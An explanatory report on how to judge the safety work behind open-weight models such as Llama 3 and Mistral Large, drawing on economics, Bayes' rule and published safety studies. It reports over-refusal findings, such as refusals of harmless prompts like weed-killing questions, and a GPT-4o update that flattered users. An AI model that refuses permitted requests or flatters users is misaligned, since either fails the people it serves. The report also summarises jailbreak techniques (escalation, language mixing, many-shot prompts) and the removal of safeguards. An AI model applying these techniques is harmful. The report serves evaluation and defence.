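# Verifying the Alignment Effort Behind an Open-Weight Model: Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Releases Compared

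## What open weights show and what they leave out

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training, can be downloaded by the public, even if the developer discloses nothing else. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, change it and train it further. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, are among the best-known developers of such models.

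Suppose a regional insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff and cannot send customer files to an outside server. It has narrowed its options to Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct and one of Mistral's Large models, both in instruct versions, which are tuned to answer requests. The insurer is a practitioner, a person or organisation that selects, adapts or deploys a model it did not train. It wants to know how much alignment effort went into each model, meaning the people, data, compute (processor time), testing and release decisions that the developer devoted to making the model behave as intended and safely. The files it downloads contain the result of that work but very little information about how it was done.

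### The two companies' releases

The main releases, with the two closed or preview launches that bear on them, are these:

- September 2023: Mistral released Mistral 7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters.
- April 2024: Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 followed in July and added a version with 405 billion.
- July 2024: Mistral released Mistral Large 2, and in November an updated instruct model under a research licence that, by Mistral's own description, covers non-commercial use.
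- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.
- December 2025: Mistral released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use.
- April 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool.
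- August 2026: Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, as Hugging Face (2026), the main platform for sharing model files, announced.
- October 2026: Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on the 15th. Mistral had opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion, on the 6th, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reported. The weights followed on the 29th.

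### What the download contains

A user who follows Mistral's instructions for Mistral Large 2 downloads the weights, a tokenizer, and a short file that gives the network's dimensions. The weights are numbers, and they take up nearly all the space. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion of them, which at two bytes each come to about 16 gigabytes. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes, and assigns each a number.

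An instruct model also needs a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer. The system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the user's message, for how the model should behave. The developer tunes the model on text in this template, so a practitioner who uses a different one is running the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. Mistral advises users of its November 2024 model to always include a system prompt, even a minimal one. Two organisations with identical weights can therefore see different behaviour if their templates or system prompts differ.

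The licence governs how a model may be used and contains no information about how it was trained. Terms differ even within one company's line. Mistral Large 4 is released under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, users may train the model further and use it commercially, but need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which has limited commercial terms.

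The last item is the model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests and limits. It is the only part of the package meant to describe how the developer made and checked the model, and the developer decides what goes into it.

The practitioner does not receive the training data or the annotation guidelines, the written rules by which paid raters judged, for instance, whether an answer about medication was helpful or reckless. Developers save intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive points in training, and a full set would let an outsider see what each stage changed. For some models, including Mistral Large 3, the developer publishes both the version from before instruction tuning and the finished one, which gives outsiders two of these points to compare. The company also keeps private its staff numbers and its records of failed tests and the repairs that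 followed. A few research groups publish nearly all of this for their own models, so withholding it is a choice and not a technical necessity.

Even the documents that accompany a model can contain little detail. NVIDIA's model card for a smaller Mistral model, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, has only the word "Undisclosed" in its entry for training data collection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observed that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out and how much compute it used for filtering. They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, none of them by Meta or Mistral, for safeguards that matter particularly when weights are open. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section, but none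 mentioned training meant to keep later users from removing the safeguards.

Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that those gaps mean the work was not done. A safeguard may be missing from a report for any of three reasons, they note: the developer never used it, the developer used it but did not write it up, or no effective method yet exists. A reader cannot tell from the report alone which reason applies.

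### From base model to instruct model

A full record of training would start with pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. At every step, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because its training text includes lists of them.

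Alignment work can start earlier, with the choice of training data. A developer may remove documents on topics such as producing pathogens so that the model never learns their contents. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. They add that filtering seems to work better for whole technical fields than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt on an OpenAI model had little effect.

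Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example requests with good answers. The model then trains on these by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, except that usually only the answer's tokens count towards the error. It learns the form of a helpful reply and, from suitable examples, the form of a refusal. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to stop harmful answers without blocking legitimate ones, so it needs examples of requests the model should decline, such as one for help with a poisoning, and of requests it should answer, such as a worried parent's question about swallowed bleach.

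Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers instead of written examples that each show one good answer. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the older version, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

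In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to find odd ways of doing so. This stage can change a model considerably in a short time. Mistral gave Mistral Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, so the model people downloaded at the end of October differed slightly from the one customers had tried at the start of the month.

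Red-teaming runs alongside these stages. Testers try to make the model fail by disguising a harmful request as fiction or spreading it over several messages, and the developer turns the failures they find into new training examples. The stages are therefore usually repeated.

Some protection sits outside the model, such as a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight guard models that label content according to a written policy the operator supplies. A company that serves a model from its own computers can require a guard model, but if it releases the weights, anyone running them can leave the guard out. Meta responded to this difference with Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which Meta's own PyTorch team wrote, the open version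 received additional safety post-training to make it more resistant to misuse when it runs without system guardrails. It shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so a practitioner could not tell from the base model's name alone which safety tuning a given copy had received.

The last step is the decision to release, which matters more for open weights than for a hosted service. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. A careful developer will therefore set conditions for release in advance. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that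 the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework for severe risks.

### Counting the effort

Each of these activities consumes something that a developer could count, at least in principle.

| Component | What a developer could count |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Documents screened and removed; compute spent on the filter |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples written; writers' hours; share of examples that concern safety |
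| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers compared; raters' hours; rounds of collection |
| Reinforcement learning | Compute; number of prompts; share of prompts scored for safety |
| Red-teaming | Testers' hours; languages and types of harm covered; failures found and repaired |
| Guard models | Labelled examples; staff time; compute |
| Release decision | Evaluations run; versions held back; length of any delay |

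The entries can't be added into a single figure because there is no agreed rate for converting hours of expert red-teaming into preference pairs, and the smallest items can matter most. Casper and colleagues cite a data filter that needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model that followed. Such a filter would add little to a total measured in compute, but it may do more to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than a much larger effort later.

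Determining how much training went toward alignment is even harder. Mistral ran three weeks of reinforcement learning for coding, defensive cybersecurity and more efficient reasoning, and reports that safety also improved by the end. Some, but not all, of that training can fairly be counted as alignment effort. Measuring it would require knowing how many processors were used and what share of the training dealt with harmful requests. Meta's use of the word "additional" is similarly hard to quantify because its announcement gives no number of examples, hours or training runs.

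Work on one model also carries over to the next. Meta produced Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can pick up some of the larger model's behavior without anyone repeating the work that instilled it. The larger model's safety tuning probably counts toward a judgement of the company, but not toward an estimate of how thoroughly somebody checked the smaller model.

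### Three separate questions

When the insurer asks "how aligned" the two models are, it is combining three separate questions. The first is how much alignment work each developer did, which has to be established from datasets, budgets, test logs and the testimony of people who were there. The second is how each model behaves, which the insurer can investigate by sending prompts to the copy on its own server and reading the answers. The third is whether either model is fit for the claims department, which depends on the model's behavior and also on who will use it, for what, under which system prompt and with what supervision.

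A model can be poorly suited to a particular use even if its developer put a lot of work into alignment. For example, a developer may have spent heavily on teaching its model to avoid describing injuries. If the model does so reliably, it would be a poor assistant for people who process injury claims, though the same behaviour might be welcome in a homework helper for ten-year-olds. In its card for the small Mistral model, NVIDIA says that building a model into a working system requires further testing with data from the intended use. Good behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of work went into it.

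The insurer could choose sensibly without learning how many hours either company spent, but it still has a reason to ask. Its own trial will cover perhaps a few thousand prompts, and its staff will soon type others that nobody on the project thought of. A credible account of the developer's red-teaming, including the languages, topics and attack methods covered, would give the insurer some idea of how much of what its own trial missed had been tested before release.

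## Why a model's behaviour does not reveal the work behind it

In what economists call hidden action, one party works in private and the other sees only a result that depends partly on that work and partly on other things. The insurer faces this problem if it tries to infer the effort behind a model from the model's good behaviour, however often it tests the copies on its own server.

Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the standard treatment, models a principal, such as an employer, who observes an outcome that depends on both chance and an agent's privately chosen effort. One of its examples is a machine repairman. Careful work makes the machine run longer on average, but a well-kept machine can still fail before a neglected one. How much the employer can learn from a given running time depends on how much more probable that time is after careful work than after careless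 work. If a part outside the repairman's control can also fail, the running time is weaker evidence of his effort, and it helps to know which part broke.

Holmström also gives an exact test of whether a second signal, *y*, tells the principal anything about effort beyond what *x* already does. It tells nothing more if the joint probability splits into two factors:

f(*x*, *y*; *a*) = g(*x*, *y*) · h(*x*, *a*)

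Effort appears only in the second factor, and *y* only in the first, so among cases with the same outcome, *y* is equally likely to take any given value whether or not the agent worked hard. If the probability does not split in this way, *y* is informative. Holmström proves that an informative signal, however noisy, allows a contract that is better for both sides, provided the signal costs nothing to obtain. His proof relies on a mathematical shortcut for describing the agent's choice, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) offers a condition that does not need that shortcut. The result about contracts is of limited use to someone who has only downloaded a file, but the test of informativeness concerns probabilities and applies to any evidence of hidden work.

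### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer did either extensive or limited safety work, and that the insurer starts with even odds. In this example, a model has a 95% chance of passing a certain refusal test after extensive work and a 60% chance after limited work. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. A pass raises the insurer's odds that the work was extensive to 1.58 to 1, a probability of 61%.

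Now suppose the developer publishes a detailed safety report and outsiders can reproduce its figures. This is hard to achieve without doing the work, so the example uses a probability of 70% after extensive work and 10% after minimal work. The ratio of 7 raises the probability of extensive work to 87.5%.

| Observation (illustrative) | Probability after extensive work | Probability after cheap work | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of extensive work |
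|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the refusal test | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| Model fails the refusal test | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Detailed report, figures replicate | 70% | 10% | 7 | 87.5% |
| No such report | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

With these numbers, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because most models pass regardless of what their developers did. The result also depends on the starting odds. An insurer that began at 3 to 1 in favour of extensive work would go from 75% to 83% confidence after a pass, so most of its confidence would come from what it believed beforehand.

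When a model has both a pass and a good report, the two ratios can be multiplied only if, for a given level of effort, a pass is no more likely with the report than without it. Multiplying them would give 11.1, or a probability of 92%. Otherwise, the ratio for the pass has to be recalculated for models that already have a good report. If the report includes this same refusal test and its figures replicate, the model is certain to pass, whether the work behind it was minimal or extensive. The ratio for the pass is then 1, and the probability stays at 87.5%. This is another case of Holmström's condition, because the pass gives no further information to an insurer who already has the report.

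The same caution applies to combining results from several benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks are not independent. If they were, five passes with a ratio of 1.58 each would give a combined ratio of about 10, or 91%. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Refusal benchmarks also often agreed only weakly with one another. Five passes are therefore probably worth more than one, but how much more can't be calculated from the five separate ratios.

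### How little safety tuning it takes

The 60% in the example is invented, but there is good evidence that little work can produce a model that refuses well. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions with answers. The harmful requests came from an existing red-teaming collection. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe replies, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They then tuned Meta's first-generation LLaMA 7B and 13B, as well as Falcon 7B, using two graphics processors and a technique that trains only a small set of added weights.

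Without safety examples, the LLaMA 7B model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

These models are old and small, and the experiment did not include deliberate attacks. But later work has found much the same in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) used a set of direct refusals, each preceded by the same short thought. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the set has 1,000 examples and the thought is "I should not answer this question!" *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that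 training on such templates can restore refusals, though it sometimes makes reasoning substantially worse. *R1-ACT* (2025) reports safety-tuning models with up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

Low-effort safety tuning can leave traces in a model's behaviour. After tuning with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, including questions like "how do I kill weeds". The wording of the examples also affected behaviour. Models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on commands did. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found similar side effects in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Two light safety-tuning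 methods raised its refusals of direct harmful requests to 100%, but they also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 36.4% with one method and 41.2% with the other.

A refusal test alone would miss all of this. A developer can also remove some of the traces with little effort. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the exaggerated caution arose partly because the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which don't take much work to write.

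### Borrowing another model's refusals

The safe replies in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* took little effort to produce because OpenAI had already taught GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of borrowing in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public examples of its answers. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's manner, including its habit of declining questionable requests, but not its knowledge. Their answers to prompts meant to elicit toxic text became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew. The researchers concluded that imitation works well for a developer that has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for annotation.

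More recent experiments support this, with reservations. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that training a small DeepSeek model on refusals generated by a Qwen model improved its average on safety tests by 14.3 percentage points, while training the Qwen model on the DeepSeek model's refusals lowered its reasoning performance by 22.6 points. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher model until it refused nearly everything, including harmless instructions, but the students trained from it did not pick up the excessive refusals. Over-refusal is therefore not a dependable sign of borrowed safety tuning.

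Imitation can also go wrong. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models refused 32.00% of harmless moral questions, against 0.52% for ordinary instruct models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken refusals that the student model already had. A developer that copies another model's refusals still has to check the result, but that may take far less work than producing the behaviour from scratch, and an outside observer sees a refusal in either case.

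### Safety scores that follow capability

A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it is more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of a dozen capability benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, 0% no relation, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

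| Benchmark | What the test covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

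The correlation may partly reflect effort, since rich developers may spend more on both capability and safety. But base models, which have had no safety tuning, still showed a correlation of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, which suggests that this is not the full explanation.

On the list of capability scores, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B Instruct 4.85, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 1.10. A safety benchmark that tracks capability would show the insurer similar scores for the two large models, even if Meta and Mistral had done very different amounts of safety work. It would also score the larger Llama well above the smaller one, although Meta tuned both.

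Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern two years later. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, in some cases negatively, and this held separately for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of refusal were an exception, as jailbreak resistance had been in Ren and colleagues' study. The main worry with broad "alignment" scores is therefore that they reflect general capability. For refusal scores, a bigger concern than capability is that training on a few hundred examples can raise them.

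The insurer is comparing only two models, and comparisons of so few can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Among seven models, those that were better at refusing harmful tasks seemed to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (+0.02).

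### When hard work lowers the score

A developer can also work hard on safety and score worse on refusals because it wants the model to refuse less. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that did better on refusal benchmarks to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. A developer that spends months teaching its model to discuss injuries, poisons and fraud with people who have good reason to ask may lose points on a strict refusal test. *Safety for Whom?* studies a version of this problem, which is how to train a model to refuse some requests within a topic while answering the rest. Mistral's stated moderation policy matters here because a low refusal rate means something different if the company intended it.

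This possibility can greatly change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose that a third of the developers that do extensive work choose a permissive policy and that their models all fail the strict test. The probability of a pass after extensive work then falls from 95% to about 63%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.06, so a pass raises the probability of extensive work from 50% to only 51%. A failure, which was strong evidence against extensive work in the earlier calculation, now lowers that probability only to 48%. Unless the insurer knows what the developer was aiming at, it can learn almost nothing about effort from the test.

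### Whether effort matters if the outcomes are good

The insurer may reply that it cares how a model behaves, not how much work went into it. If a model tuned with 500 borrowed refusals behaves exactly as well as one that took a team a year, the insurer has no reason to prefer the second. This is right for behaviour the insurer has observed, and it is a useful reminder that large safety budgets can be spent badly.

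But the insurer observes only a sample. If it runs 3,000 prompts and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 200,000 prompts a year, that could still mean up to about 200 failures. This estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones staff will type, and there is most reason to doubt light tuning when they differ. The two light methods in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* were perfect on direct requests but less reliable when the model had to piece together the harmful purpose from fragments. A claims assistant that reads long files may well face this situation. Testing another 500 prompts drawn from old claims would probably help more against this risk than the developer's account of its red-teaming.

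Effort matters more when the insurer expects to use the developer's next model too. The copy on its server will not change, but if it upgrades in a year, good behaviour that came from a lucky choice of teacher model may not return. Holmström notes that when a situation repeats, chance tends to even out and poor conduct is easier to detect. Reputation also gives developers some reason to keep up standards. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* summarises his argument that people on a fixed wage still work hard to show the market their quality, but that this fully solves the incentive problem only under certain conditions.

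Reputation can also lead developers to misdirect their effort. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from narrow models of pay for performance to ones in which employees have several tasks. In those models, rewarding the task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others. If buyers treat a refusal score as proof of careful work, developers have a reason to concentrate on the score.

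Good outcomes do not settle questions of liability, which arise only after a bad one. If the assistant gives a claimant dangerous advice, the insurer may have to explain why it thought the model suitable, and a passed refusal test is weak support for that judgement. How much more it would need depends on the applicable law. Holmström describes arrangements in which the principal saves money by paying to investigate the agent's work only when the result is bad enough. An employer can write such an arrangement into a contract, but a company that downloaded free weights usually has no contract under which to ask for the developer's records, so it needs to gather its evidence before using the model.

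## What Meta has published about Llama 3 and its later open models

The easiest evidence for the insurer to gather is the developer's own account. For Llama 3 this is mainly *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a long technical paper with about a dozen pages on safety. Most of the safety results concern the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so an insurer that runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 released in April 2024 has to check, for each result, whether Meta tested a model similar to the one it runs.

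### Filtering and safety tuning

Meta first filtered the pretraining data, partly to remove websites likely to contain personal information, and then measured how often the base models reproduced their training text word for word. The 405B model did so 1.13% of the time on runs of 50 consecutive units of text and 3.91% on runs of 1,000. Meta presents these figures together, but the first covers only English; the rate for all languages is 1.03%. Meta also describes the rates as roughly on par with Llama 2's, although they are nearly 30% higher at both sizes it compares: 0.26% for Llama 3 against 0.20% for Llama 2 among the smallest models, and 0.60% against 0.47% among the 70B models. The absolute differences are small, and nobody outside Meta can repeat the test without the training data.

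Meta then tuned the model for safety, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Workers at outside data vendors wrote most of the examples. Meta found these examples prone to error where the policy was subtle, so it built AI-assisted tools to check them. It also generated attack prompts automatically and rewrote older refusals to fit a new guideline on tone. It collected both harmful requests and borderline prompts that deserve an answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

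Meta found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number, which fits the earlier finding that a few hundred examples can change a model's refusals. Its 8B model also needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. The number of examples would therefore be a poor way to compare how much care went into two models. The safety section gives neither this number nor the hours annotators worked.

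### Violation rates and false refusals

Meta tracked two rates when tuning Llama 3. The violation rate is the share of test prompts for which the model's answer breaks a stated safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate prompts that the model refuses. Meta reports both because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. People wrote more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or capability, including single questions and longer conversations.

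Meta then compared the 405B model with two commercial systems and one open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Meta reports that Llama combined with a guard model was at least as safe as the commercial systems in every supported language. Without the guard, Llama broke the policy significantly less often than the open-weight competitor but wrongly refused requests more often. Meta shows the rates in charts and gives no absolute figures in the text.

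In a footnote, Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce these numbers, because the prompts are internal, and gives this as its reason for not naming the competitors. The insurer can't tell whether the open-weight competitor came from Mistral.

Keeping test prompts private is useful because a developer can't train on prompts it has never seen. Meta did this in a separate comparison of answer quality, withholding about 7,000 prompts from the teams building the model. But it used the safety benchmarks during development, adding training data while watching how both rates moved. Llama 3 therefore had the advantage of being tuned towards these tests, unlike its competitors.

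The competitors' developers also had their own policies. One of Meta's sample adversarial prompts asks the model to search for erotic massage parlours in Calgary, which another company might choose to allow. For both reasons, the comparison is probably biased in Llama's favour, though nobody outside Meta can work out by how much.

Some of the findings are useful without the exact rates. Safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, so Meta had to collect data for each. Meta also tested "many-shot" attacks, in which the user fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and reports that targeted training neutralised them even with 256 examples. In another test, which is closer to what a claims assistant does, Llama answered questions about long documents containing information that could be misused. Meta found it significantly safer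 than one of the commercial systems but more inclined to refuse.

### Red-teaming

Meta's red team included specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and the content problems of particular regions. They found that conversations of several messages led to more harmful answers than single questions. Testers got past refusals by telling the model which phrases to leave out, by asking it to add a disclaimer, or by starting with a mild request and escalating. Mixing languages in one conversation also worked. When testers asked for several tools at once, early versions of the model could make a harmful call along with the harmless ones.

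The list is useful because the insurer can try each of these attacks on its own copy. It is weaker as evidence of effort, since many of the techniques were already well known and a developer could assemble much of the list from published research. The failures tied to early versions of Llama are harder to make up. But Meta does not report how many testers took part, how many hours they spent, or how often each attack succeeded, and it does not separate the failures it fixed from those that remained at release.

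### Cyberattacks and weapons

Outsiders can do more to check the cybersecurity results, because Meta obtained many of them with CyberSecEval, its own public set of tests. One test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a submitted document. The attacks succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less vulnerable than Mistral's Mixtral. This is one of the few places where Meta's safety section names a Mistral model.

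Some results differed considerably by model size. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of prompts meant to make it run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. In a simulated phishing test, a Llama 3 70B judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts and 14% of the 405B model's attempts as having deceived the target. The target was also Llama 3 70B, so the test is weak evidence of how people would respond.

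Meta also had the models attack a vulnerable computer on their own. The 70B model failed to gain access in all 20 of its runs, and the 405B model failed in all 23. With so few runs, these results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true success rates of up to about 14% for the 70B model and 12% for the 405B.

Meta ran an uplift study to measure how much better people carry out cyberattacks with Llama than with the tools they already have. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each first attempted a simulated attack with access to the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant improvement in how many phases of the attack they completed, and *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reports the same conclusion.

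All participants worked without the model first, so its effect can't be separated from practice, fatigue or any difference between the two challenges. And a result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a moderate benefit unless the researchers show how large an effect they could have detected. *CyberSecEval 3* also recommends monitoring usage to reduce the risk of phishing, but that advice is for models on a responsible company's servers, and nobody monitors a copy on an attacker's own computer.

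In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Participants had either no formal training or some training and practical experience. Control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on its accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and probability of success, across four stages from acquiring the agent to delivering it.

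Meta found no significant uplift overall or for either model size or kind of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. A preliminary study included a power analysis to calculate how many participants the main study needed, but Meta has not published that calculation, the number of teams, or their scores. Outsiders can therefore judge the study's design but not how strongly the data support its conclusion.

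### Llama Guard 3

Llama Guard 3 is a guard model that Meta made by tuning Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and answers. It covers 13 categories of harm, including privacy and specialised advice, plus the abuse of tools that run code. Meta measured the effect of screening both the inputs and the outputs of the 405B model:

| Language | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
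| English | −86% | +102% |
| German | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −60% | +27% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −48% | +29% |

Meta's headline figure is a 65% average reduction in violations, which matches the mean of the eight rows. Meta does not give the average rise in false refusals, which works out to 45.5%.

These are all relative changes, and we can infer little from them about daily use without the starting rates. Suppose Llama alone broke the policy on 5% of adversarial English prompts and wrongly refused 4% of borderline ones. Adding the guard would cut violations to 0.7% and raise false refusals to about 8%. If the false refusal rate had started at 20%, it would rise to about 40%, and claims handlers asking about injuries might find the assistant unusable.

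Practitioners can limit false refusals by screening only outputs. In English, this reduced violations by 75%, compared with 76% for screening only inputs, and raised false refusals by 25% instead of 95%. Practitioners can also switch off categories they don't need. In English, the full guard reduced violations by 70% on specialised advice and 60% on privacy, the two categories an insurer would probably care about most. In its model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta warns that guard models are difficult to compare because each should do best on tests that match its own policy.

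### Which claims an outsider can check

The weights and the guard model are public, but most of the tests and records behind the paper are not. An outsider can therefore treat Meta's main claims in three ways:

| What an outsider can do | Claims |
|---|---|
| Re-run the test | Success of prompt injection; compliance with malicious code prompts; the effect of Llama Guard 3 on the outsider's own prompts |
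| Check that the figures agree | Llama Guard 3's average effect; reproduction of training text compared with Llama 2; the cyber uplift result, which appears in two papers |
| Take Meta's word | Data filtering; the mix of safety data; violation rates against unnamed competitors; red-teaming; the scores in the weapons study |

Agreement between figures is weak evidence, since a careless study can still get its arithmetic right and both papers on the cyber study come from Meta. The claims that outsiders can re-test are about how the model behaves, while nearly all the claims that would show how much work Meta did are in the last row. Still, the paper is more informative than a bare statement that Meta tested for safety, because it describes the methods in enough detail for specialists to criticise them and includes unflattering results, such as the 21.7% for prompt injection.

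### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises how little Meta disclosed about weapons. It quotes Meta's statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1 405B, calls this vague, and argues that such reporting makes risks hard to assess. The criticism is fair about the result but a little harsh on the method, which the Llama 3 paper describes at some length.

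They argue more broadly that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what the model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals, and the second shows whether the refusals work. A model may give no dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses, and a model that only refuses could still give that help if the safeguard fails.

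Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four commercial models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. If OpenAI had released the weights of both models and somebody had trained the refusals away, the two would have been about equally dangerous judging by the first test, even though o1 looks much safer on the second.

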